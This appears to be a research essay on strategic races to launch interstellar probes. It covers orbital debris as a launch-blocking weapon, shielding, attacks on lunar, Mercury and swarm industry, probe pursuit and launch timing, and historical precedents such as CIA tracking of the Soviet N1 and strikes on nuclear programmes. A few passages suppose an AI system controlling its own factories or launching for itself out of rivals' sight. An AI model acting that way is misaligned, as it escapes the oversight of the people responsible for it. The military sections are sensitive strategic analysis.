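With an average of ten collisions per rocket, a builder would have to launch about 15,000 rockets for an even chance of getting one through. With an average of 100, no conceivable number would be enough. The world launched about 2,000 tons of payload in 2024, so at that rate even the smaller amount of debris would take about six years to launch. Launching it would cost $12 billion at Moorhouse's price of $1,000 per kilogram, and he expects prices to fall by about 98% over 15 years. His conclusion that money would not be the main barrier still holds after the corrections.

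These are still minimum figures. Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, because not all debris would be the ideal size and not every hit would be fatal. The attacker would also have to keep adding debris, because air resistance at an altitude of 500 kilometres removes fragments of one to five millimetres within days to months.

The nearest thing to such a weapon today is far smaller. PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* (2025) describes a suspected Russian plan to release hundreds of thousands of pellets into the orbits of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, compared with about 12 trillion grains in the 12,000-tonne case. The suspected weapon could do great damage to satellites without making it much harder to leave Earth.

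### What shielding changes

If a shield stops all but one in p of the hits that would have been fatal, the model becomes

E[C] = nσvT/p

Shielding the rockets helps far more than sending extra ones, because the number of rockets needed grows exponentially with the expected number of collisions per rocket, E[C]. With 100 expected collisions, 37% of rockets would get through if their shields stopped 99% of hits, and 90% would if the shields stopped 99.9%.

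The International Space Station already carries suitable shields. A thin outer sheet shatters the fragment, the pieces spread out across a gap, and a thicker inner wall stops them. For a two-gram aluminium fragment travelling at ten kilometres a second and a gap of 20 centimetres, Moorhouse calculates that the inner wall must be 0.66 centimetres thick. However, he omits the fragment's mass, and including it gives 0.83 centimetres. Covering a Falcon 9 rocket would then take about 13 tonnes of aluminium instead of his 10. A single solid plate would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick and would weigh about 75 tonnes, more than twice as much as the empty rocket.

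The walls of rocket tanks, which are about half a centimetre thick, already provide part of that thickness. By the formula Moorhouse uses for a solid plate, about 3.5 millimetres of aluminium would stop a millimetre grain, so an ordinary tank might survive many of the hits that he counts as fatal. Engines and thinner parts would still need protection. Fragments a centimetre across are much harder to stop, but each weighs as much as 1,000 of the grains, so the attacker would have to launch about 1,000 times the mass for the same number of hits.

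Moorhouse thinks shielded rockets would more likely than not get through the debris, but he is unsure whether someone could make debris that shields fail to break up. Another possibility is to clear the debris. In *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force*, Fox (2026) compares debris to mines, which people should avoid laying but can deal with afterwards.

### Using debris to shut others out

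Debris in low orbit would do little harm to a builder whose industry is already in space and no longer needs supplies from Earth. Dauntless Space argues that space resources and assembly could soften the effect of a nuclear explosion in low orbit, and the same reasoning applies to debris. The first mover may therefore have the most to gain from closing low orbit after it has left.

Moorhouse describes two ways this could happen. In the first, an actor based on Earth sends out a craft that can build a complete, self-sufficient industry, then fills low orbit with debris to block other launches while that industry grows. He doubts that rivals would let it finish. Launch sites are very hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and a cargo of thousands of tonnes of sand would be hard to explain to inspectors. Other countries could also launch before the debris blocked them, and their craft would only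 need to delay the first mover. An actor strong enough to defeat all this opposition could probably have taken control of Earth without the debris.

In the second scenario, the actor first builds a self-sufficient base on the Moon, where other countries would find it harder to intervene, and sends debris from there. Escaping the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with around 32 to reach low orbit from Earth. But material falling from the Moon arrives too fast to stay in low orbit. Moorhouse estimates that slowing it in the upper atmosphere would take ten to twenty passes of about ten days each, giving others three to six months to react. Loose sand would mostly burn up or miss, so the actor would need steerable vehicles. Their capacity would limit the amount of debris, much as rocket capacity does on Earth.

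The delay may not protect rivals who can reach the Moon only from Earth. If they need more than a few months to prepare, low orbit could become dangerous before their first craft is ready. Moorhouse suspects that other ways of preventing launches, such as sabotage or shooting rockets down, could be far more effective than debris.

### Lunar bases

Reaching the Moon would be the easier part of stopping the preparations. A Soviet probe struck it in 1959, and the trip takes about three days. At first there would be few targets, and some would be vulnerable. An electromagnetic launcher several kilometres long would stop working if it lost one section, and the first factories would probably depend on electronics from Earth.

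While the base depends on outside supplies, rivals can attack it or cut those supplies off. Cutting them off would be easier to reverse. Both options become less effective as the base makes more of its own parts, so rivals would do best to act early, when the base looks most like an ordinary mine or research station. Rivals with no spacecraft near the Moon would find it especially hard to tell the difference, or to check whether an attack had worked.

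### Asteroids and Mercury

At Mercury, travel time starts to favour the builder. An industry there that doubles every year grows by a quarter between one good launch window and the next. Rivals who attacked once per window would have to destroy at least a fifth of it each time just to stop it growing. If it doubled every month, they would have to destroy about 93% each time.

The number of targets also grows. In the Mercury plan, one successful attack could destroy the first square kilometre of panels, but the builder would have about 19,000 square kilometres of collectors in orbit by the time it could power its first fast probe. Attacking the mines or the launcher might then be more useful than attacking the collectors, but a cautious builder would have spares.

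Asteroid mines would be spread more widely. A mission to the middle of the asteroid belt on a low-energy path takes about 15 months, and attacks on several asteroids would arrive at different times unless rivals planned them around the slowest trip. The builder might see the attackers coming for most of that time. Machinery for throwing rock or beaming power might also serve as a defence, so attacking a well-developed site would be much riskier than attacking a new mine.

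### A partly built swarm

A complete Dyson swarm could be surprisingly fragile. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how soon collectors would start to collide if nobody steered them and their orbits became random. The time is roughly

t ≈ t_orb/(2πF)

where t_orb is the time a collector takes to go round the star and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months. Once collisions begin, the fragments destroy other collectors, and in Lacki's simulations the whole swarm could break up within days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, that a full swarm left on random orbits would immediately destroy itself.

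A partly built swarm is much safer. If it covered 0.1% of the sky around the Sun, a typical collector would go about 160 years before being hit. If the collectors for a thousand-probe fleet were spread through the same space, that time would be hundreds of billions of years. Disabling their steering would not set off a chain reaction soon enough to be useful, so rivals would have to destroy them one by one. Spreading the collectors out makes them harder to damage as well as harder to find.

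Jordan Stone suggests a less violent method, in which an actor builds its own collectors closer to the Sun and shades its rival's. The rival might respond by moving its collectors closer still, and this race could continue until the collectors melted or could no longer get rid of their heat. Stone thinks the side with the best design might win, which makes a lasting balance between several owners less likely.

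Shading the builder's collectors from long range would take an enormous amount of material. Collectors on lower orbits move faster and soon leave the line between the Sun and their target, so a swarm of them would on average block only the fraction of sunlight that it covered. If the builder's collectors were spread all around the Sun, halving their power would take a swarm large enough to block half of the Sun's light. A dedicated shade could be far smaller if it stayed close to its target. If the builder's collectors were gathered in one place, a shade 1,000 kilometres away would need to be only slightly larger than the collectors. It would have to use thrust to stay there, and the builder could move the collectors or attack the shade. But shading does no permanent damage, so rivals could use it while they were still unsure of the builder's intentions.

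### Interfering with the launch itself

Stone also compares two strategies for taking control of the stars. One actor sends a probe to Alpha Centauri as soon as it can, while the other first builds a swarm around the Sun. He expects the second to win, partly because whoever dominates the solar system could interfere with the lasers that push the other's probe. Early interference would leave the probe travelling more slowly. If the probe also relied on lasers at home to brake, interfering later would make it fly past its destination.

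The early kind of interference has to come almost as soon as the lasers start, because the probe reaches escape speed from the solar system within about an hour. The later kind doesn't work against a probe that carries its own engine for braking.

Blocking the beam is physically possible. An array ten kilometres across emitting 1,800 gigawatts of laser light would produce a beam about 17 times as intense as sunlight near the Earth. The beam would heat a dark metal sheet to about 670 K, well below the melting point of aluminium. But the sheet would have to be as wide as the beam and stay in its path while the array moved around the Sun. It would also have to survive the builder's attempts to remove it, so rivals could hardly manage this unless they already had a strong position nearby.

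### Measures short of force

Export controls, sanctions and refusals to sell components can work as long as the builder depends on suppliers abroad. Even a factory that makes most of its own parts may need a few that are very hard to produce, such as advanced chips or the high-precision gears in humanoid robots.

If the thousand-probe fleet's 63,000 square kilometres of collectors were made of iron half a millimetre thick, they would weigh about 250 million tonnes. If one part in 10,000 of that mass had to come from Earth, the builder would need to import 25,000 tonnes, more than twelve times the payload mass launched in 2024. Rivals could hardly miss that traffic and would have many chances to interrupt it. If the collectors were 100 times lighter, the imports would fall to 250 tonnes, or two Starship loads, and the builder could stockpile them before anyone imposed controls.

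Export controls work only if the countries that make the critical parts cooperate, and they would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips, robots and rockets. They also give the builder a reason to develop substitutes, and advanced AI might greatly speed up that work. Financial and trade sanctions would probably hurt a company more than a state, and they might barely affect an AI system that controlled its own factories.

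The remaining option is a matching programme, in which rivals build their own mines, collectors and launchers. This can keep the builder from dominating the solar system and puts rivals' craft close to the builder's, though it doesn't stop the launch by itself. With suitable craft already nearby, rivals could cut the 15.5-month response assumed earlier to the six months needed to confirm the evidence and decide. If the builder's industry doubled every month and rivals recognised its purpose at one hundredth of the critical level, they would still have almost three weeks to spare. But the builder could easily mistake those craft for the start of an attack.

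## Could anything be done after the probes had left?

Rivals who failed to stop a launch could still intercept the probe in flight, overtake it with a faster one, cut off a laser it still needed, or fight for the star system after the probe arrived.

The probe's speed largely decides whether a pursuer can succeed. Suppose a probe leaves at speed v₁ and a pursuer follows at a higher speed v₂. When the pursuer leaves, the probe is ahead by v₁ multiplied by its lead, the time between the two launches. The gap closes at v₂ − v₁, so the pursuer catches up after

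t = v₁ × lead/(v₂ − v₁)

If the probe travels at 0.10c and the pursuer leaves five years later at 0.12c, the pursuer catches up after 25 years of flight. It has then covered three light years, well short of the 4.37 light years to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The pursuer needs only about 44% more energy per kilogram than the probe.

A lead is much harder to close near the speed of light. If the probe travels at 0.99c, a pursuer at 0.999c needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and takes 110 years to make up a one-year lead. By then both craft are 110 light years away.

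Since no pursuer can travel faster than light, there is a limit to the lead that rivals can make up before the probe reaches a target at distance L:

longest lead = L × (1/v₁ − 1/c)

| Speed of the first probe | Alpha Centauri | Star 100 light years away | Galaxy 2.5 million light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 39 years | 900 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 4.4 years | 100 years | 2.5 million years |
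| 0.8c | 1.1 years | 25 years | 625,000 years |
| 0.99c | 16 days | 1 year | 25,000 years |

Rivals may therefore have years to overtake a slow early probe, but only weeks if it is going to a nearby star at close to the speed of light. They have much longer if the target is another galaxy. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, being faster by one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later.

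### The best time to launch

If later probes keep getting faster, everyone has a reason to put off leaving. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap and showed that the waiting should eventually end. His "wait calculation" assumes that the available speed doubles every h years. If the trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed, someone who waits t years before leaving arrives after

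t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/h)

years in total. This is shortest if they leave when the trip itself takes h/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. Anyone who leaves earlier can be overtaken, and anyone who leaves later arrives later.

In an example from Centauri Dreams, a ship with an initial speed of 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away. If speed doubles every century, the formula gives a wait of about 640 years, followed by a 144-year trip. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes a similar answer from Kennedy, a 635-year wait and a 145-year trip. Kennedy commented on the Centauri Dreams article that the calculation could be crucial in a race to settle a particular world, because a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last.

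Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, added the speed-of-light limit. He estimated that the top speed of vehicles had doubled every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, waiting for a faster vehicle stops being useful once the trip takes less than about 22 years. The best launch speed is 19.6% of the speed of light for Alpha Centauri and 57% for a star 16.6 light years away. Heller warned that small changes in the growth rate make a large difference. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that nothing in the past forty years supports the trend.

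In an industrial explosion, the best speed would be higher and the wait shorter. The next table applies Heller's approach to a trip to Alpha Centauri, starting on the day a side could first launch at 0.1c. It assumes the energy available per kilogram of probe doubles each time industry does, and it ignores braking.

| Doubling time of industry | Best launch speed | Wait before launch | Total time until arrival |
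|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.28c | 15.5 years | 31 years |
| One year | 0.76c | 7 years | 12.5 years |
| One month | 0.98c | 10 months | 5.3 years |

A probe that left immediately at 0.1c would take 44 years, so it would arrive 13 to 38 years after one sent by a side that waited.

People who discuss such races online disagree about whether this makes rushing pointless. Some argue that slightly faster probes launched a few years later would beat rushed ones. Others reply that each side would launch as soon as its probes were about as fast as physics allows, because nobody could overtake them after that. With yearly doubling, the first argument would apply for roughly seven years after 0.1c became possible, and the second would apply from then on.

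The change might come sooner if a side has to land a heavy factory, because the fuel needed for braking would limit its speed. Once both sides have reached the highest speed from which they can stop, they gain nothing by waiting longer.

Extra resources also add much less speed to a rocket than to a probe launched by a fixed launcher. The Daedalus design had a mass of 54,000 tonnes, including a 500-tonne payload, and was meant to reach 0.12c without braking at its target. If it used half of that speed change to brake, it could cruise at about 0.06c. By the rocket equation, a ship ten times as heavy, with the same payload and also braking, could cruise at about 0.09c. With a fixed launcher, ten times the energy would roughly triple the speed.

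If industry doubled every year, the rocket's builder would still benefit from waiting. After 3.3 years it would be able to build the heavier ship, which would cut the trip to Alpha Centauri by 24 years. But the same design would need a launch mass of about three billion tonnes to cruise at 0.2c, so a race between such rockets would probably stay at speeds where overtaking is possible.

Sandberg expects the richer side to win, but this depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. The poorer side could concentrate its energy on a few targets, but the richer side could do the same if it found out. Once both sides reach the same speed limit, the poorer side might launch probes that will probably fail, hoping that one gets through and the richer side's probe is lost.

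A side that launches second can also settle closer stars first and use their resources to go further. In Sandberg's example, one group travels straight to a target 200 light years away at 0.83c, taking 240 years. The other can manage only 0.55c at first, but by gathering resources on the way it arrives in 214 years. It has to spend at least seven years gathering them, and no more than about forty. He thinks the first group makes a serious mistake by not sending its faster probes to the nearby stars as well.

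### Probes that still need help from home

If the probe needs a laser in the solar system to slow down, rivals have decades after the launch to seize, destroy or block that laser. A probe travelling to Alpha Centauri at 0.1c arrives after nearly 44 years, and the light that slows it must leave the solar system more than four years before that, which gives rivals about 39 years.

A careful builder would probably avoid this design. To focus a one-micrometre infrared beam at Alpha Centauri, the laser array and the sail would each have to be about 320 kilometres across, compared with about ten kilometres for the launch.

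Rivals might also persuade or force the builder to recall the probe. A radio message sent five years after launch would catch up with a 0.1c probe in under seven months. But this only works if the builder designed the probe to respond to a recall command, and a builder who expected pressure could leave out that capability.

### Finding a probe in flight

An interceptor has to find the probe, which soon becomes very faint. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates how brightly a fast craft would glow as sunlight and thin gas heated it. It estimates that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect objects larger than 50 centimetres at about 1 AU. At 100 AU, an object moving at 0.1c would have to be at least 100 metres across according to the abstract, or about 400 metres according to the detailed results.

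A probe a metre or two across, travelling at 0.1c, would disappear from view within hours, since it would cover 1 AU in 83 minutes and 100 AU in under six days. Hoang and Loeb note that most sky surveys discard objects that move across the sky very quickly, though this matters less for a probe heading almost directly away from the telescope.

A laser launch would be easier to follow while it lasted. If the sail scattered 1% of the beam, the sail would fade to about magnitude 26 by the end of the month of acceleration. A large telescope could barely detect that with a long exposure, and once the lasers stopped, the probe would be too faint to see.

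Faster craft might be detectable in other ways. Yurtsever and Wilkinson suggest in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) that a large craft travelling near the speed of light would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space, perhaps enough for observers on Earth to detect. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) proposes looking for starlight reflected by the craft. The frequency of that light depends on the craft's speed and the viewing angle, so observers may have to search too wide a range for the method to be useful. Neither method looks promising for a probe that weighs a few kilograms.

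### Hitting it, or guessing where it is going

Even a tiny interceptor could destroy a probe if it hit it. For the 0.12c pursuer, a one-gram pellet would strike with the energy of about four tonnes of TNT. But the probe could dodge. If it changed its sideways speed by only one metre a second soon after rivals lost sight of it, after 30 years it would be about 950,000 kilometres from its expected path, more than twice the distance to the Moon.

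Rivals could try to fill that area with dust, but even a single one-microgram grain per square metre would add up to nearly three million tonnes. A guided interceptor would need much less mass. However, if it first detected the probe from a million kilometres away, it would have less than three minutes to steer into the probe's path.

Decoys would make interception even harder. A hundred decoys, each weighing 1% as much as the probe, would double the energy needed for the launch and leave rivals with 101 objects to track. Interception looks hopeless against a launch of millions of real probes.

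Decoys help less against overtaking, because rivals don't need to find the probe if they know which star it is going to. The builder would have to hide the destination. The initial direction of travel is a good clue, but a probe with a fusion engine for braking could also use that engine to turn. Turning by ten degrees at 0.1c would increase the launch mass by about 23%. At Sandberg's figure of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, a probe that could turn by up to ten degrees could reach any of about 16 systems within 50 light years.

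Rivals with far more resources could send a faster probe to all 16 stars. If they could not, the builder might secure one star unopposed and from there reach some of its neighbours first. Rivals that sent a probe to the wrong star would still gain that star.

### Can the first arrival hold the star system?

Sandberg's analysis of launch timing assumes that nobody can take a star system from its first owner. Jordan Stone thinks that depends on how long the owner has been there. He expects the first arrival to have no more than a few years' lead, and estimates that it couldn't build an early Dyson swarm for about 20 years. He thinks fights between spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker until then.

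Stone estimates that once a swarm exists, the defender has an advantage of about 5 to 1, and possibly as high as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defending swarm could use a fifth of its output to hold off an equal swarm attacking with all of its output. These ratios are his judgements, not results from a model. He argues that the defender can react at once with local material and repair damage with few resources, while an attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago.

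Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion for wars between whole galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, but warns that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about specifics. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he points out that invading ships must carry the fuel they need to slow down, because they can't count on equipment at the destination to slow them. Some military theorists, however, believe space favours the attacker, since it offers little cover and no terrain to fortify.

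Millidge's argument is less useful for a young settlement. The first arrival has to brake too, and it may not yet have the telescopes or weapons to exploit a latecomer's weakness. The latecomer's exhaust might also be too faint to detect. Suppose it used a fusion engine to slow down from 0.1c over a year, and all the exhaust's energy came out as light. From 100 AU away, a craft with a one-tonne payload would appear at about magnitude 24, which a large telescope could detect. A craft with a 30-gram payload would appear at magnitude 35, far too faint for any present telescope.

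The growth rate would again matter a great deal. If the 0.12c pursuer left eight years after the 0.10c probe, it would reach Alpha Centauri about eight and a half months late. An industry that doubled every year would have grown by only about 64% in that time, so the two sides might be fairly evenly matched. If it doubled every month, it would have grown nearly 400-fold.

A rival who only wanted to destroy the settlement could use a missile that never slowed down. At 0.2c, it could leave almost 22 years after the first probe and reach Alpha Centauri at about the same time. But it would cross 1 AU in 42 minutes, leaving little time to search the system for a machine that might still be no bigger than a seed. Aiming would be easier if rivals waited until they could detect the settlement's heat, but light takes more than four years to travel each way. If industry there doubled every year, it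 would be more than 400 times as large by the time even a laser beam fired as soon as rivals saw the heat could reach it.

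## What does the history of secret weapons and space programmes show?

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop an interstellar launch, but governments have often watched a rival build something large and worrying. These cases help test the claims that a big project cannot be hidden and that a government that finds one will act. The closest precedent is the Soviet attempt to put people on the Moon, which the United States followed by satellite for most of the 1960s. Nuclear programmes are less like a launch, but they provide much more evidence about when governments attack.

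### How the CIA followed the Soviet Moon rocket

The Soviet government approved the N1, a rocket about as big as the American Saturn V, in September 1962. Its launch complex in Kazakhstan was far too large to hide from satellites. The assembly hall was 240 metres long and 60 metres high, and the pit for the first launch pad was about 215 metres long and up to 42 metres deep.

American photo-interpreters noticed the work in the summer of 1963, according to *Moon in the Crosshairs* (Day and Siddiqi, 2003). At first they could see little more than barracks for construction workers, so they labelled the site a support area. By early 1964 they had spotted three concrete plants and the foundations of a very large building, and in April they declared it a launch complex, which they called Complex J. Workers didn't start digging the first pad until September, and the interpreters soon saw the pit.

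Analysts took much longer to work out what the complex was for. In January 1965 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would build a very large rocket, but thought it might be meant for a space station. That October, CIA analysts estimated that Complex J would cost $300–360 million, close to the cost of NASA's Saturn V launch site. Assuming that the launch site took up about the same share of the budget as in the Apollo programme, they concluded that the whole Soviet programme would cost $10–18 billion. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)*, they still could not tell whether the goal was a Moon landing or a space station. A panel of advisers was just as cautious, calling the visible activity "not inconsistent with a manned lunar landing program" in the CIA's *Conclusions Reached by Space Intelligence Panel*.

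The rocket finally appeared on its pad in December 1967. Analysts measured its length from photographs as 102.1 metres, about three metres too short. President Johnson heard about Complex J in early 1966 and about the rocket as soon as satellites found it, according to The Space Review.

Definitive proof of a landing programme came even later, in November 1970, when the Soviets began testing a lunar lander in Earth orbit. By then more than seven years had passed since the barracks went up, and Americans had already walked on the Moon. The Space Review incorrectly dates the tests to 1969.

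### What the analysts got wrong

The slow pace of construction puzzled the CIA. Its analysts correctly expected the Americans to land first, but their reasoning was partly wrong. They thought the Soviets had little to gain from finishing second, so a project this slow was probably not part of a race, but the Soviet leadership decided in August 1964 to race Apollo to the Moon. The work was slow partly because the defence ministry had cut that year's construction budget from 11 million roubles to 7 million, and by May the money had almost run out.

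Better spying in 1963 might not have revealed what the Soviet N1 rocket was for, because the government had not yet decided. It had approved the N1 as a general-purpose rocket, which might launch space stations, missions to Mars or military satellites. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell told NASA that the Soviets had rejected a Moon landing for the time being. Day and Siddiqi think this was true at the time, although construction was already under way. A rival can therefore detect a facility before its owner has decided how to use it, and the same could easily happen with mines and solar collectors in space.

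Estimates of the N1 rocket's thrust did not steadily improve. In 1965 analysts put it at five million pounds, about half the true figure. An annotated copy of the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* gives that figure as 9.7 million. The 1967 estimate itself was 8 to 16 million, a wide range that included the true figure. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) narrowed the range to 12 to 14 million, which was too high. Analysts also expected each Moon landing to need two N1 launches, but the Soviets planned to use one.

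They did better on timing. The 1967 estimate ruled out a landing before mid-to-late 1969, and in the same week the Soviet government approved a schedule that set the landing for no earlier than the third quarter of that year.

The most surprising intelligence failure was that the CIA missed the first launch, on 21 February 1969. The rocket exploded before it climbed high enough for the American listening station and radar in Turkey to detect it, and nobody looked for wreckage far from the pad. Four months later, the CIA still believed that the first flight had not taken place. *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968*, an article in The Space Review, reports that British intelligence did record the launch, but a former CIA analyst doubted this because he thought the British would have told the Americans.

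A second N1 blew up on its pad on 3 July. Seismic sensors around the Soviet Union registered an explosion, but a satellite did not photograph the damage until 3 August. The satellite then had to send its film back to Earth, so an interpreter first saw the wrecked pad in mid-August, about six weeks after the accident.

Other people knew much less than the CIA. After losing the race, Soviet officials denied having taken part, and many Western journalists believed them for almost twenty years. Even the CIA learned mainly what the Soviets could not hide. In 1964 it could list more than a hundred space medicine researchers, because they published papers. It knew almost nothing about the secret bureaus that designed the rockets, and it mentioned the rocket programme's leader, Sergei Korolev, only once. An AI-run design programme inside a data centre would probably be at least as hard to observe.

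The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* finds no evidence that NASA sped up Apollo because of what satellites saw of the Soviet Moon programme. The intelligence reassured officials that they could win without reckless shortcuts, and it helped NASA defend its budget. In late 1963, when President Kennedy had no evidence of a Soviet Moon programme, he began to lose interest in Apollo.

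### Nuclear projects found late, or missed

Nuclear projects are often much smaller than the N1 complex, and some have escaped notice. The start dates for the secret projects are approximate.

| Project | Size | Work began | When rivals knew | Time until open attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 complex | Two pads and a 240-metre assembly hall | 1963 | Seen in summer 1963, identified as a launch complex in April 1964 | Never attacked | Four failed launches, then cancellation |
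| Indian nuclear tests | A few underground shafts | Mostly years earlier, with about a month of final work | After the first tests | Never attacked | Five devices tested in May 1998 |
| Osirak, Iraq | One 40-megawatt reactor | 1979 | Public from the start | Under two years from the start of building | Destroyed in June 1981 |
| Al Kibar, Syria | One reactor in a building less than 50 metres wide | 2001 | Identified in spring 2007 | About half a year | Destroyed in September 2007 |
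| Natanz, Iran | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2000 | Public in August 2002 | Almost 23 years | Heavily damaged in June 2025 |
| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain | 2007 or earlier | Public in September 2009 | Almost 16 years | Heavily damaged in June 2025 |

India's 1998 nuclear tests are the clearest example of a failure to detect preparations. In 1995 American satellites saw work at the test site, and Washington confronted India with the evidence. India held back, but it learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 its engineers did much of the work at night and put equipment back in its usual place before morning. The CIA learned of the first tests from India's public announcement. Confronting a builder early may therefore stop one attempt but make the next one harder to find.

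Syria hid its reactor inside a plain building in the desert, without visible defences that might have drawn attention to it. Satellites could photograph the building all along, but not its interior. The reactor was nearly finished when Israel obtained photographs from inside, which showed that it closely resembled one in North Korea.

Iraq hid even more. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The war gave American planners strong reason to look for these sites.

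The claim that large projects cannot be hidden holds for a rocket complex in open desert, but not for every project that matters here. A Dyson swarm would be like the N1 complex, but far easier to see. A 30-gram replicator, or a laser array assembled from ordinary satellites late in the preparations, would be harder to detect, more like the reactor inside the building at al Kibar.

### When governments attacked

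Israel acted quickly in Iraq and Syria partly because it wanted to strike before either reactor started up. Bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. Each country's programme also depended on one main site. Before attacking Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel tried to delay the project through diplomacy, according to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*.

Open attack on Iran came much later, but its rivals used sanctions and negotiations in the meantime. Global Security Review also lists the killing of nuclear scientists and the Stuxnet computer attack, which damaged centrifuges. Lawfare published a count of 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, in which assassination was the most common method, ahead of air strikes. Fuhrmann's survey, which covers attacks on facilities and materials, includes only a dozen or so occasions. How often detection appears to lead to action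 therefore depends heavily on whether secret action is counted.

In the most systematic study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. Their statistical tests found that this was more likely when the two states had previously been in a violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed strongly. Fear of military retaliation and the prospect of international condemnation did not seem to deter states.

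In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran part of the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the finding holds under different assumptions.

The result on retaliation seems to conflict with the individual cases. Fuhrmann writes that the United States decided against bombing China's programme in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 partly because officials expected the military consequences to be too severe. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared condemnation abroad. In 2007 George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb al Kibar because he expected a severe political backlash.

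A likely explanation is that the study groups attacks with serious plans. Fear of the consequences may do little to stop a government from planning an attack but much more to stop it from carrying one out, and that difference matters greatly to a builder.

Open attacks outside an existing war were rare in the period Fuhrmann surveyed. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors while they were at war, and the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway were part of the Second World War. None of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons had its nuclear facilities bombed before it finished its first weapon. Rivals knew about several of those programmes, and some rivals made serious plans to attack. Egypt considered bombing Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant.

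Whether rivals attacked a nuclear programme depended a great deal on who owned it. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. All the states without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked were undemocratic, though several democracies also considered or built the bomb. If the pattern holds for launches, rivals would react much more strongly to an old enemy's project than to an ally's, even if the two looked the same through telescopes. The pattern offers little guidance on how rivals would react to a launch by a private company, and none on a launch by an AI system acting for itself.

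### Did the attacks cause delay?

Osirak is the most disputed case. The blog Duck of Minerva quotes a claim that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good, and contrasts it with the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose 2004 policy brief *The Osiraq Myth* challenged the idea that the raid was a success.

Later evidence from Iraqi sources supports much of Reiter's criticism. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that Iraq had no secret weapons programme before the raid and started one in response. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but ten years later it was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor if Israel had left it alone. France had supplied it for peaceful use, and international inspectors were monitoring it. The raid seems to have made Iraq more determined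 and better at hiding its work, which helps explain why American bombers missed so much in 1991.

Al Kibar is better evidence that an attack can stop a programme. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments condemned Israel. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor, but it had relied heavily on North Korean help and so could not easily start again. In Norway, a major raid in 1943 delayed German production of heavy water by only a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock.

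The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not support the claim that air strikes always work. They may stop a programme for a while, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. States with advanced programmes may respond by trying harder.

The 2025 strikes on Iran raised the same problem on a larger scale. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran announced a third enrichment site. Israel attacked the next day. It bombed facilities and openly killed several nuclear scientists, a combination that an analysis from Georgia Tech calls unusual. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan.

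An early American military assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, predicted that the strikes would make an Iranian bomb more likely. This was an opinion written within days of the first attack, and is weaker evidence than the Iraqi sources on Osirak.

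A builder's industry in space could recover from an attack more easily than any of these programmes. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor from foreign suppliers. Self-replicating factories would not need outside suppliers or depend on any one site. If an attack missed a few of them, the builder could respond by scattering and hiding the rest.

### What carries over to an interstellar launch

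Analysts could recognise Complex J because NASA was building a similar site in Florida and its engineers told the CIA what a Moon programme would need. Analysts could also compare the reactor at al Kibar with a known one in North Korea. Nobody has built an interstellar launcher, so rivals would have to work out from theory what one should look like, and a builder might choose a design that they had not considered.

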